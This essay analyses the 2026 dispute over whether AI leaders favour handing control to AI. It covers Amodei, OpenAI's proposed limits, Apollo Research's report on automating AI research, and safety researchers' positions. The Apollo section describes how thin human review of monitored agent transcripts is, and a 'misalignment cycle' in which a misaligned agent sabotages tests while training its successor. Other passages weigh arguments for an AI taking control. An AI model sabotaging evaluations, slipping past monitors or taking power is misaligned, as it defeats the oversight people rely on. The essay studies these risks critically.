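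Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*), the same phrase Altman had used at the DealBook Summit. He had a "mixed" view of letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He thought this would often be desirable and would save many lives. But he also thought companies might need to slow or stop some uses of AI to give people time to adapt to job losses, and to limit how far AI could build its own successors without human supervision.

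The distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but many real decisions involve both. Suppose a health service lets AI decide which patients see a specialist first. Each decision is a task, and the AI may make it better than an overworked doctor. Over a year, though, those decisions amount to a policy on who gets care. If the AI also advises the ministry on the health budget, and no official understands the advice well enough to reject it, people will have lost some control without anyone voting to give it up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quoted in her article on the dispute, similarly worries less about killer robots than about people no longer understanding finance, politics or science.

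Amodei seems to recognise the difficulty, since he wanted humans to supervise AI when it builds more AI. He did not say how he would tell when many separate tasks had added up to governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he also did not address his previous remarks. An Anthropic spokesperson had told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control in public and that the company trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by the article.

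Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows these companies closely, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements and thought Axios had been uncharitable. He noted that people already hand some decisions to AI when they ask it to write software. The closest he came to finding support for a handover was a slide from a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's safety policy, possibly the one Mills described. He doubted that the slide had gone through full corporate approval.

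### The companies' interests

Nearly everyone Axios quoted against the alleged Anthropic view works for one of Anthropic's competitors. Mowshowitz thought "top AI executives" in the article was "largely code for a line often communicated from OpenAI". He also quoted Andrew Curran, who writes about AI on X, describing some of Altman's recent comments as "thinly veiled jabs" at Amodei. A company that says it will keep people in charge can attract customers who suspect that its rival won't.

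Amodei made the same complaint. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that Amodei accused other executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and said they repeated slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Suleyman's support carries some weight because he competes with Anthropic, although the complaint may also have been a convenient way to criticise other rivals.

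The complaint has some merit. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are all building AI that does a growing share of work without help. Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90% of its code in September and was speeding up the development of the next model. None of the three has said it will limit itself to tools that need a person for every step. Castro suggested that the executives' positions might be closer in practice than their language implied. Altman and Amodei gave the same answer in November to the central question of whether AI should govern people.

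Anthropic also had commercial reasons to deny the story. It had started selling shares to the public the week before, and on the day of the dispute they fell below their initial price. Newly listed shares often lose value in their first days, so the fall can't be attributed to the Axios article without evidence that investors cared about it. But a chief executive in that position would want to answer a damaging article quickly, whether or not it was true.

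### Did the talk cause the backlash?

Mills reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing decisions over to AI, because they feared it was fuelling a public and political backlash. As an example of the backlash, she cited Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, who had told Axios that week that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". His remark shows that he saw some political advantage in opposing rule by machines.

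The executives' frustration is better evidence of what executives think than of how the public reacted. They may have seen private polling, or they may assume, as journalists often do, that gloomy or arrogant remarks lose support. If they are right, they have a strong reason to avoid replacement rhetoric, and the public may hear less of it even if no one in the industry changes their mind about replacement.

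The public had many other reasons to be angry with AI companies in those months. Workers were losing their jobs or expecting to lose them. Castro cited a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in the year, in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. In October a hacker used AI agents to break into more than a hundred company websites. On 24 November, the day before the free will article, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether some unreleased models were safe to release at all. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions.

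Someone who turned against Anthropic that week could have been reacting to any of these. No known poll asked the same people about several AI developers shortly before and after 25 November, which would have been the direct way to find out. If such a poll had shown trust in Anthropic falling further than trust in OpenAI, the article would be a likely cause, because a story about electricity bills or hacking would probably have hurt both. A change would also have been hard to detect, since most Americans had no opinion of Anthropic a year earlier.

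Studying only the remarks that provoked a public reaction would also make such remarks seem more damaging than they usually are. People remember the Lin interview and the "god in a box" slide because of the reaction they provoked, but AI workers have presumably said many similar things in interviews that hardly anyone watched.

Still, the disputes establish some things that a poll would miss. Critics searched old posts, slides and interviews for evidence of what AI leaders believe, and found enough to embarrass two chief executives. Anthropic's head felt he had to respond within a working day, and the leaders of both companies publicly committed to human control, which opponents can now quote back to them.

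### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI went further on 30 November with the article "People must remain in control of the future", signed by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. Altman and Brockman wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and that this was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quoted their commitment that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Both men thought every leading developer should be willing to say the same.

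They proposed two principles: an "evolving" limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, and a requirement that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each new level of ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, described this as a proposal for the leading companies to agree on.

Altman and Brockman also argued, as quoted by Faisal, that even a perfectly aligned AI, if it were vastly beyond our understanding, "may also be beyond our control". Many supporters of a handover think it would be safe to give power to an AI once people were sure that it shared their values. The article rejects that view and argues that people should keep control even if the AI is good.

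The practical details were much weaker. Downes noted that the article referred to a measure called perplexity as a standard for tracking progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it depends on the text the testers choose, and it doesn't measure whether people can understand, correct or switch off the model. Two systems with the same perplexity could pose very different risks if one only answered questions while the other ran a company.

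The reception was partly mocking. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared the announcement to a headline from the satirical newspaper The Onion and sarcastically wished someone could do something about the problem. The joke is fair in that Altman runs one of the few companies that could slow down. However, if OpenAI slowed down alone, its competitors might overtake it, which is presumably why Altman and Brockman wanted shared limits. Their critics could reply that it is easy to make a promise that depends on everyone else agreeing.

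Hours earlier, Amodei had published "We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2", a 4,000-word essay calling for a "speed limit" on AI development. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #197* that the essay also set out five things Amodei thought AI legislation should include. Landymore reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help improve later ones. Both companies were now asking for restraint, but Anthropic's request concerned the speed of AI development, while OpenAI's concerned how intelligent AI becomes.

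### Why some readers didn't believe Amodei

On 5 December, Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic had expressed support much more explicitly. Williams also pointed to the company's background in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many supporters in AI safety and at Anthropic. He considers handoverism mainstream in the movement, and cited Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover.

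That estimate is an impression, not a survey result. Even if it were accurate, most of the community would remain unconvinced, so no one could infer Amodei's view from it. Explicit statements by his colleagues are more relevant, though they are still other people's opinions. They suggest that people who favour a handover can reach senior positions at Anthropic, and that the company's future decisions might not follow Amodei's stated view. Williams is right that someone could infer support for a handover from Amodei's remark about AI distributing resources, but Amodei's remarks about staying in charge support the opposite inference.

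The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) raised a different objection in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He accepted for the sake of argument that Amodei wants democracies to govern AI, but asked why they had not been allowed to decide whether to build it. Amodei has described AI as "a general labor substitute for humans". Lovely thinks no electorate would vote for this, or for letting AI improve itself, and he asked Amodei on X whether any country would.

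Lovely also collected Amodei's comments on how democratic control would work. In a February interview, Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, but said he wouldn't do this now because legislatures are so slow. In September, CBS asked whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he feared that a single government could abuse it as easily as a company could. He preferred some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments, which he said would take years to arrange. Yet he has also written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as next year, in which case the oversight would come too late.

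Amodei could reply that voters did not approve cars or the internet in advance either, and that legislatures are free to restrict Anthropic whenever they like. That would be a good answer if he thought AI was an ordinary technology, but it is weaker because he has warned that AI could be the most serious threat to national security in a century. Lovely compares the situation to an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to governments having a say in its use. But Lovely's argument would apply equally to Altman or Wang, and it doesn't show that Amodei lied about wanting humans to govern.

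### What a believable denial would need

A denial is weak evidence when someone would make it whether or not it was true. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive privately favours a handover. After a hostile article, perhaps 95% of executives who favoured one would deny it, as would 99% of those who didn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the executive favours a handover falls only to:

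0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 49%

An action is better evidence of whether an executive favours or opposes a handover if one group is more likely than the other to take it. If 20% of executives who favour a handover would make some sacrifice to prevent one, compared with 60% of those who oppose it, seeing an executive make that sacrifice would lower a reader's estimate of the chance that the executive favours a handover from 50% to 25%.

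Delaying a new model by six weeks is costly, so Anthropic's decision to do it is good evidence that the company takes safety seriously. It is weak evidence of who Anthropic wants in charge, because a careful supporter of handing power to AI would also want time to make the AI secure and aligned before trusting it. OpenAI's claim that even perfectly aligned AI should have limits is better evidence on that question, because a supporter of a handover would have less reason to make it. The claim would be more convincing if OpenAI named a limit, let someone outside the company measure it, and said what it would do if a competitor exceeded it.

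A more convincing denial from Amodei would begin with the remarks Mills quoted and explain which ones he still stands by and how an AI that distributes resources differs from one that governs. It would also name some decisions that should stay with people even if AI would make them better, because the two views lead to different choices only in those cases. Lovely would presumably ask for an elected body with the power to stop Anthropic's work, and for Anthropic to accept its decision.

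Outside researchers can already check part of what Anthropic told Axios by testing whether Claude tries to avoid human oversight, which is easier than finding out what a chief executive privately believes. If a model passed, that would show that the company had kept its word about that model, but not what it plans to do with a later one that it trusts more.

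## How safety researchers have responded

According to the blogger Scott Alexander, almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism. They disagree about whether humanity should ever choose to hand control to AI. In his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover", Alexander finds it plausible that aligned AIs in positions of control would serve human interests best, according to a summary in *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026).

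### Condemning successionism

Some researchers have openly attacked successionism. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, condemned it in a 2026 essay, and Jan Kulveit included his own objections in his account of why it spreads. Open attacks make safety researchers harder to mistake for successionists, but they may also publicize a view that most people have never heard of.

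Commenters under *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argued about whether such attacks help. Richard Ngo thought Kulveit's post escalated "memetic warfare" between AI safety and accelerationism, in which each side spreads ideas designed to damage the other. One commenter felt bad about "manufacturing ammunition" for this fight. Another replied that humanity needed good ammunition because its survival depended on winning. That commenter said successionism might stay so distasteful that ignoring it would be enough, but didn't want to rely on that.

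Whether a hostile slogan against successionism would help probably depends on the audience. Most Americans already reject a future run by AI, so they hardly need one. People inside AI companies matter more, and a slogan that treats them as enemies could make the undecided ones defensive. But ignoring successionism won't keep it obscure, because someone as famous as Elon Musk has written about humans as a bootloader for AI.

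Condemnations of replacement can also overlook some of the people who favour it. The post *Alignment and Succession: The Ideology of Successionism* argued against people who would fill the universe with whatever maximises some formula for value, such as entropy or a measure of intelligence. A commenter agreed, but pointed out that someone could want to replace every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, without maximising anything. The commenter compared this with imagining a better forest. They would be delighted if it existed and would happily let it replace some poorer forests, but not all of them, because variety also has value. The comparison works better for adding something to the world than for replacing people, because people, unlike forests, can object to being called lower quality.

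The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, has tried to undercut the successionist case in a different way. It proposed "neutralization" of AIs, which would remove any grounds for claiming that they deserve rights or that their interests outweigh ours. Mowshowitz called the proposal "extremely terrible and mistaken", arguing that it would damage alignment and turn AIs and their makers into adversaries. He thought people who don't want AIs that are both dangerous and worthy of rights should consider not building them. So researchers who agree that AI should not replace humanity can still disagree sharply about what people owe to AI.

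### Keeping people in control

Other researchers reject both a handover and succession. According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed what Dean Ball calls the "silent consensus" that machines will take over. Leike's position shows that support for a handover isn't universal among people who have worked on alignment at Anthropic, even if Axios's sources spoke of a "consensus".

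Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, also wants people to keep control, and has described how they might do so by using AI to monitor and restrain other AI. Aligned systems would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to stop them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz reports that Barak thinks people will fail at this on the present path and quickly lose control. Success would also require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

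Misaligned AIs could become able to cause a catastrophe even if aligned AIs stayed far ahead of them. Suppose that misaligned AIs have one-eighth of the ability they would need, and that the abilities of all AIs double every four months. The misaligned ones would be able to cause a catastrophe in a year. Preventing this would require either slower progress or aligned AIs that strengthen the world's defences at least as fast as the misaligned ones improve.

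Mustafa Suleyman's draft humanist code at Microsoft is a developer's version of the commitment to human control. In November 2025 he had announced that Microsoft would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning AI that works on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, within limits that people set. He contrasted it with an open-ended system that acts with a high degree of autonomy. AI limited in this way is easier to reconcile with human control than AI that runs whole institutions. But a company can revise its own code when a competitor pulls ahead, and researchers who study gradual disempowerment worry most about competition.

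### How much of their research companies have automated

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has asked governments to find out how much control AI companies have already given up over their own work. Its November report, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), defines "handoff" as the transfer of AI research and development to AI agents. Handoff is complete when no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorises the work.

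This is much narrower than handing society over to AI, but it could lead to that by accident. A company that doesn't control how AI agents build its next model can't promise that the model will leave people in charge.

Pistillo and colleagues divide the process into three functions:

| Function | What AI agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the work | At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 90% of the code; at OpenAI, agents put in 5.7 workdays for each human workday | Give directions and combine the results |
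| Reviewing the work | Automated monitors check most of what other agents do | Read a small selection of the cases that monitors flag |
| Making decisions | Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February | Set the broad direction and approve major steps, such as releases |

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000, which amounts to at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

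A small sample can reveal a common problem, so reading a tiny share isn't necessarily careless. If the 50 were a random sample of the flagged transcripts, a problem that affected 6% of them would have about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a given week, while one that affected one in a thousand would have only a 5% chance. But the sample isn't random, because AI filters and summarises the flagged cases before people choose which to read. Human review is therefore only as reliable as the AI that precedes it, and reviewers won't see a transcript through this process if the monitors never flag it.

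The main danger Pistillo and colleagues describe is a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned agent that helps train its successor could pass on its goals and sabotage the tests that would have exposed them. The more capable successor could then do the same. They note that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned. This makes the first step of the cycle plausible, though it doesn't show that any company has started one.

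Companies have a strong incentive to remove the last people from the process. Pistillo and colleagues explain it with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI works 100 times as fast as people, automating 90% of the work makes the process about 9 times faster, and automating 99% makes it about 50 times faster. Automating the last 1% then doubles the speed, to 100 times the original. This assumes that people take as long as before to do their share, but Anthropic says that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which also suggests that people slow the process down.

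The report is less careful about decisions. Its summary says companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and decisions about releasing models. But the main text says such consequential decisions remain under human control, and predicts that agents may soon begin to take them over. The 26% figure doesn't resolve this contradiction, because an agent can lead a research project without the authority to release a model.

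Pistillo and colleagues want CAISSI, a US government centre for AI standards, to set up a task force that would quickly write a minimum standard for reporting on handoff. Companies currently choose what to disclose and how to measure it, and some expect to complete handoff in 2027 or 2028. Common measures would also make it possible to check whether a company had kept a promise to slow down.

Apollo has an interest here, since it offers a monitoring product called Watcher. But the proposal asks for information that companies already collect, and people on both sides of the handover question can support it. Even someone who would trust an aligned AI with the world should want to know whether a misaligned one is training its successor. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives another reason to watch the process as well as the finished models: tests of today's models can't show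 what the next generation will do.

### Alexander's five models of handover

People who discuss handover often have different arrangements in mind. Alexander named five, and Parekh shows them as points on a slider that starts with human control today. The names borrow from politics and religion:

| Model | What the name refers to |
|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | The followers of Kemal Atatürk in Turkey's army, who several times removed elected governments in the name of protecting the secular republic |
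| President Claude | Anthropic's AI model, in the office of a head of state |
| Parliament of Angels | An assembly of benevolent beings, so that no single one rules |
| Night Watchman | The "night-watchman state" of political philosophy, which protects people from violence and theft and otherwise leaves them alone |
| God | A being with nearly unlimited power and wisdom |

The night watchman comes so near the end of the slider because no one could overrule it, even though a night-watchman state does less than most presidents. Voters can remove a president who interferes in everything, but an AI that rarely acted and could stop any rival would have the final say over which rivals to stop. For the same reason, the important question about a Kemalist AI would be who decides when the republic needs protecting.

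Alexander seems to prefer the fifth model, according to Teslo, who quotes his reasoning. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction "for itself and for humanity", and he asks why they shouldn't just tell it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

Given his assumptions, this is hard to fault. An AI that was wiser than anyone and wanted what was good for people would presumably leave them whatever freedom they needed, and a human veto could only make its decisions worse. If people would be miserable without control over their own future, the AI would know that and give control back.

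Teslo doubts the assumption that anyone could ever establish that an AI was so benevolent. Apollo's report makes the doubt more concrete, since companies can't yet tell all of their misaligned models from aligned ones. If people were wrong about a godlike AI, they couldn't take back what they had given it. It is also unclear who would have to be convinced, because a few hundred people at one company might be sure of the AI's alignment long before anyone else had examined it.

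Jack Despain Zhou, who writes the newsletter Tracing Woodgrains and regards Alexander as a role model, reacted against the proposal itself. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) is subtitled "No man is a singleton", a singleton being a single power that controls the whole world. One example that troubled Zhou was a friend who prompted Claude to find a faster way through a Pokémon game and came away with a world record for a game the friend had never speedrun. The example shows that people can lose something when a machine does a thing for them, even if it does it better and nobody gets hurt. Alexander could reply that a good AI would know this too, and would leave people enough to do for themselves. But then people would be running things only because the AI chose to let them, which is what many opponents of handover object to.

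### What *AI 2040* proposes

Teslo considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of a handover, although it is mainly a plan for delay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with five others at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended either in human extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* presents "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

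The two governments do this by agreeing to a mutually verifiable ban on "intelligence explosions", in which AI improves itself at a rapidly increasing rate. According to *AI 2027's Author Returns with a Plan to Change the Ending*, the world then spends a cautious decade solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also force AI labs to be more open.

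The delay addresses the most obvious problem with Alexander's fifth model, since it gives researchers ten more years to learn how to tell whether an AI is aligned. It also gives people outside the companies time to argue about what they want. But it does not resolve Teslo's objection about consent, because a deal between two governments would not show that most of humanity agreed to what came afterwards.

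Even in the slow version, economic growth would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. According to the argument about gradual disempowerment, dependence on human labour protects people's influence. That dependence would be nearly gone several years before superintelligence arrived. Spreading power widely, for instance through citizens owning shares in the AI systems, could make up for the loss, but people's influence would then depend on whether their ownership remained secure.

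"Reversible" would also need a precise meaning. A country could keep the legal right to switch off its AI systems after most people had forgotten how to do the work themselves. By then, switching them off could itself cause a disaster. The plan would be more convincing if each stage included a test of whether people could still manage without the AI introduced in the previous stage.

### Mowshowitz's alternative

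Zvi Mowshowitz opposes handing control to AI but thinks most others who oppose it have no plan. He argues that once superintelligence exists, strong pressures will push people to give it control, and that every proposal he knows of for resisting those pressures either leads to something worse or is too unstable to last. The only option he finds no worse than a handover is "to not build superintelligent AIs in the first place".

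He called Barak's post excellent of its type, but said it illustrated the problem, since Barak's approach depends on a cap that Barak doesn't know how to implement. He also thought OpenAI's article on keeping people in control was excellent. But he thinks most AI leaders, who know that a handover is unwanted, have no better solution and fall back on phrases about democracy that everyone will applaud.

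Mowshowitz also quotes a post by "roon", an OpenAI employee, about the pressure within the industry. Roon wrote that opposing handoff was easy in principle, but that for decades the most successful organisations had been those most willing to bet on machines. In roon's account, organisations end up "giving more of oneself" to bringing that future about, whatever their original goal. If roon is right, a company's good intentions at the start won't prevent this, because competition rewards companies that compromise.

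Mowshowitz's argument faces two objections. First, he has shown only that he knows of no stable way to control a superintelligence. Someone else might find one, and he says he would welcome a better plan. A researcher could reasonably answer that people should find the plan before they build the machine. Second, a ban would also be unstable, because the competition that pushes companies to hand over control also pushes them to build. But if a ban starts to fail, governments still have some time to repair it, whereas people who have lost control of a superintelligence may not get a second chance.

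AI 2040 depends on a similar international agreement, but uses it to delay superintelligence instead of ruling it out. So the two plans may differ little in practice for the next few years. They would lead to different decisions only when researchers announced that they had solved alignment and someone had to decide whether to believe them.

### Should safety researchers stop helping to build it?

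The division over handover overlaps with a disagreement over whether people who fear AI should work at the companies that make it. Alexander criticised a strategy called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), in which staff who think their employer is recklessly endangering the world leave and explain why. He wanted to keep open what he calls Plan C, in which the more careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can, use the lead to make it safer, and release it only when a less careful competitor is about to catch up.

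Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has admired Alexander since his teens. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) compares Plan C with an American technology entrepreneur's openly nationalistic plan. He says the two plans differ greatly in tone but propose nearly the same thing, which is for the "good guys" to build dangerous AI quickly before the bad guys can.

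In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. But he points out that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, so the two disagree less in practice than it appears.

A mass resignation of safety staff at the more careful companies could make the world less safe if those companies would use a six-month lead to fix serious flaws. But if they would use it mainly to build the next model sooner, the staff who stayed would be helping to bring the danger closer. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run by at least six weeks gives Alexander's argument some support, though a short pause doesn't show that the company would give up its lead when a rival was close behind.

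### How many safety researchers favour a handover?

According to Parekh, Teslo guesses that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the big AI companies supports some version of handover, and she thinks the share is higher among people in core roles inside those companies. Williams repeats the estimate without limiting it to people outside the companies.

The figure comes from conversations with people Teslo met in San Francisco, who were probably more sociable, more willing to talk about the subject and more likely to live in the city than safety researchers in general. Even a random sample of 50 people in which 35% favoured a handover would have a margin of error of 13 percentage points.

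A larger problem is that the guess, like the word "handoverism", groups people who welcome rule by AI with people who are only resigned to it. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, appears on Parekh's map of opinions as someone who "expects" a handoff, which could mean either. A useful survey would ask safety researchers separately whether they expect a handover, whether they want one, which of Alexander's five models they would accept and what proof of alignment they would require first. For example, a researcher might accept a night-watchman AI after 30 years of testing and still oppose everything the companies are planning.

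### Could replacement rhetoric make safety warnings more believable?

When an executive speaks cheerfully about humanity's successors, people who have warned about such attitudes look less paranoid. Gary Marcus, for example, responded to Musk's October bootloader post by recalling Torres's earlier warnings. To readers who had thought that no powerful person could want humanity replaced, the post seemed to be evidence that one did.

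But the post was evidence only about what Musk wants, so someone could find his ambitions alarming and still doubt that anyone can build superintelligence. Focus groups run by Engagious suggest that real incidents do more than executives' warnings to change people's minds about the technical danger, though they didn't test celebratory statements such as the bootloader post.

Apollo's report may be a better model for safety researchers who want to use what the industry says about itself. It quotes companies about things they are in a position to know, such as how few transcripts people read, and even a reader who distrusts the companies can use these admissions. That reader would learn much less from an executive's view of humanity's place in the cosmos.

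### Do researchers look like part of the same project?

Replacement rhetoric may also damage trust in safety researchers by making people think it comes from them. In the article that criticised Alexander, Buterin writes that someone who believes superintelligence could destroy the world within three years, and who sees that the people building it believe this too, would naturally ask whether the builders were in "some kind of death cult".

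Zhou, for example, lists several things that had given him the same bad feeling, including Musk's bootloader post, Alexander's godlike AI, Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" and Anthropic's "God in a box" slide. He grouped Alexander with Musk even though Alexander wants AI to serve human interests, which Musk's post didn't mention. The investor Bill Gurley grouped people even more broadly when he wrote on X that "many in the AI community" believe humanity should or will hand over the world. His post had 136,000 views when Parekh reproduced it, and readers could easily have taken it to include safety researchers who oppose a handover.

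These are only three writers, and all follow AI closely. But two of them admire Alexander and were still disturbed by what he wrote. If sympathetic readers can read a safety writer's hopes as a kind of replacement rhetoric, less sympathetic ones probably will too.

Torres goes further and argues that the resemblance is real. They say much of the AI safety movement also expects posthumans to replace us, and disagrees with accelerationists mostly about which posthumans and how soon. Some evidence supports this. Eliezer Yudkowsky once wanted people to build superintelligence, and Alexander has written about the conditions under which he could accept AI as our successor. A researcher who hopes to upload their own mind may also find it natural to talk about biological humans as a temporary stage.

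But expecting something, or accepting it under strict conditions, is different from working towards it. Yudkowsky was a teenager at the time and has spent much of his career trying to prevent what he had hoped for. Alexander says almost everyone in the field rejects successionism. Leike and Barak want people to stay in charge. Many safety researchers, such as those who test models for dangerous abilities, do work that doesn't depend on any view about posthumans. AI 2040 proposes spending a decade keeping the process reversible, which hardly anyone who simply wanted to get rid of humanity would suggest.

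Torres could answer that a careful futurist would also want delay, to get the right successors. That is true of some people, so support for a pause doesn't reveal what someone ultimately wants, which also makes the charge difficult to disprove. Safety researchers could answer it more clearly by saying whether they think people who wish to stay biological should keep their land, income and vote, and whether they would oppose an AI that took these away to give everyone else a better life. A researcher who said yes to both would be hard to describe as part of the project Torres fears.

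### Are extinction warnings marketing?

Replacement rhetoric may also make all talk of extinction look like advertising, because a company that says its product could end humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. When the same person warns of extinction one year, raises billions for an AI company in another, and later calls humanity a successful bootloader, listeners may decide that he says whatever draws attention, and may then stop listening even to people who have nothing to sell.

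In September 2026 the suspicion became a political campaign. After news of a resignation from an AI company spread widely online, accounts on X began accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) says their central claim was that safety concerns are a "psyop" (psychological operation), perhaps on behalf of Big Tech. The accounts also said the warnings promoted left-wing or globalist agendas, or were meant to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic.

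Johnston found that industry insiders and political groups were doing much of the work of promoting the argument that the warnings are marketing, and that it had gained influence with several politicians and the White House. If he is right, part of the industry benefits from spreading this argument, because people who believe it are less likely to support regulation. Johnston is a party to this dispute, since he founded the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for AI companies to take safety more seriously. But he concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism.

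In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Their opposition doesn't fit the simplest version of the charge against them, that they warn of catastrophe to win regulations that would keep smaller rivals out. A more modest version fits better, in which executives believe at least part of what they say, enjoy the attention it brings, and resist the rules that would follow from it. Teslo's impression of sincerity came from people who build AI rather than those who market it.

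The charge that extinction warnings are marketing is weakest against people whose income doesn't depend on AI. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. But parts of the safety field have financial ties to AI companies even where nobody works for them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the largest donors to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first big investment round. A sceptic may therefore question the independence of every group he has funded, including those that want to stop Anthropic from building superintelligence.
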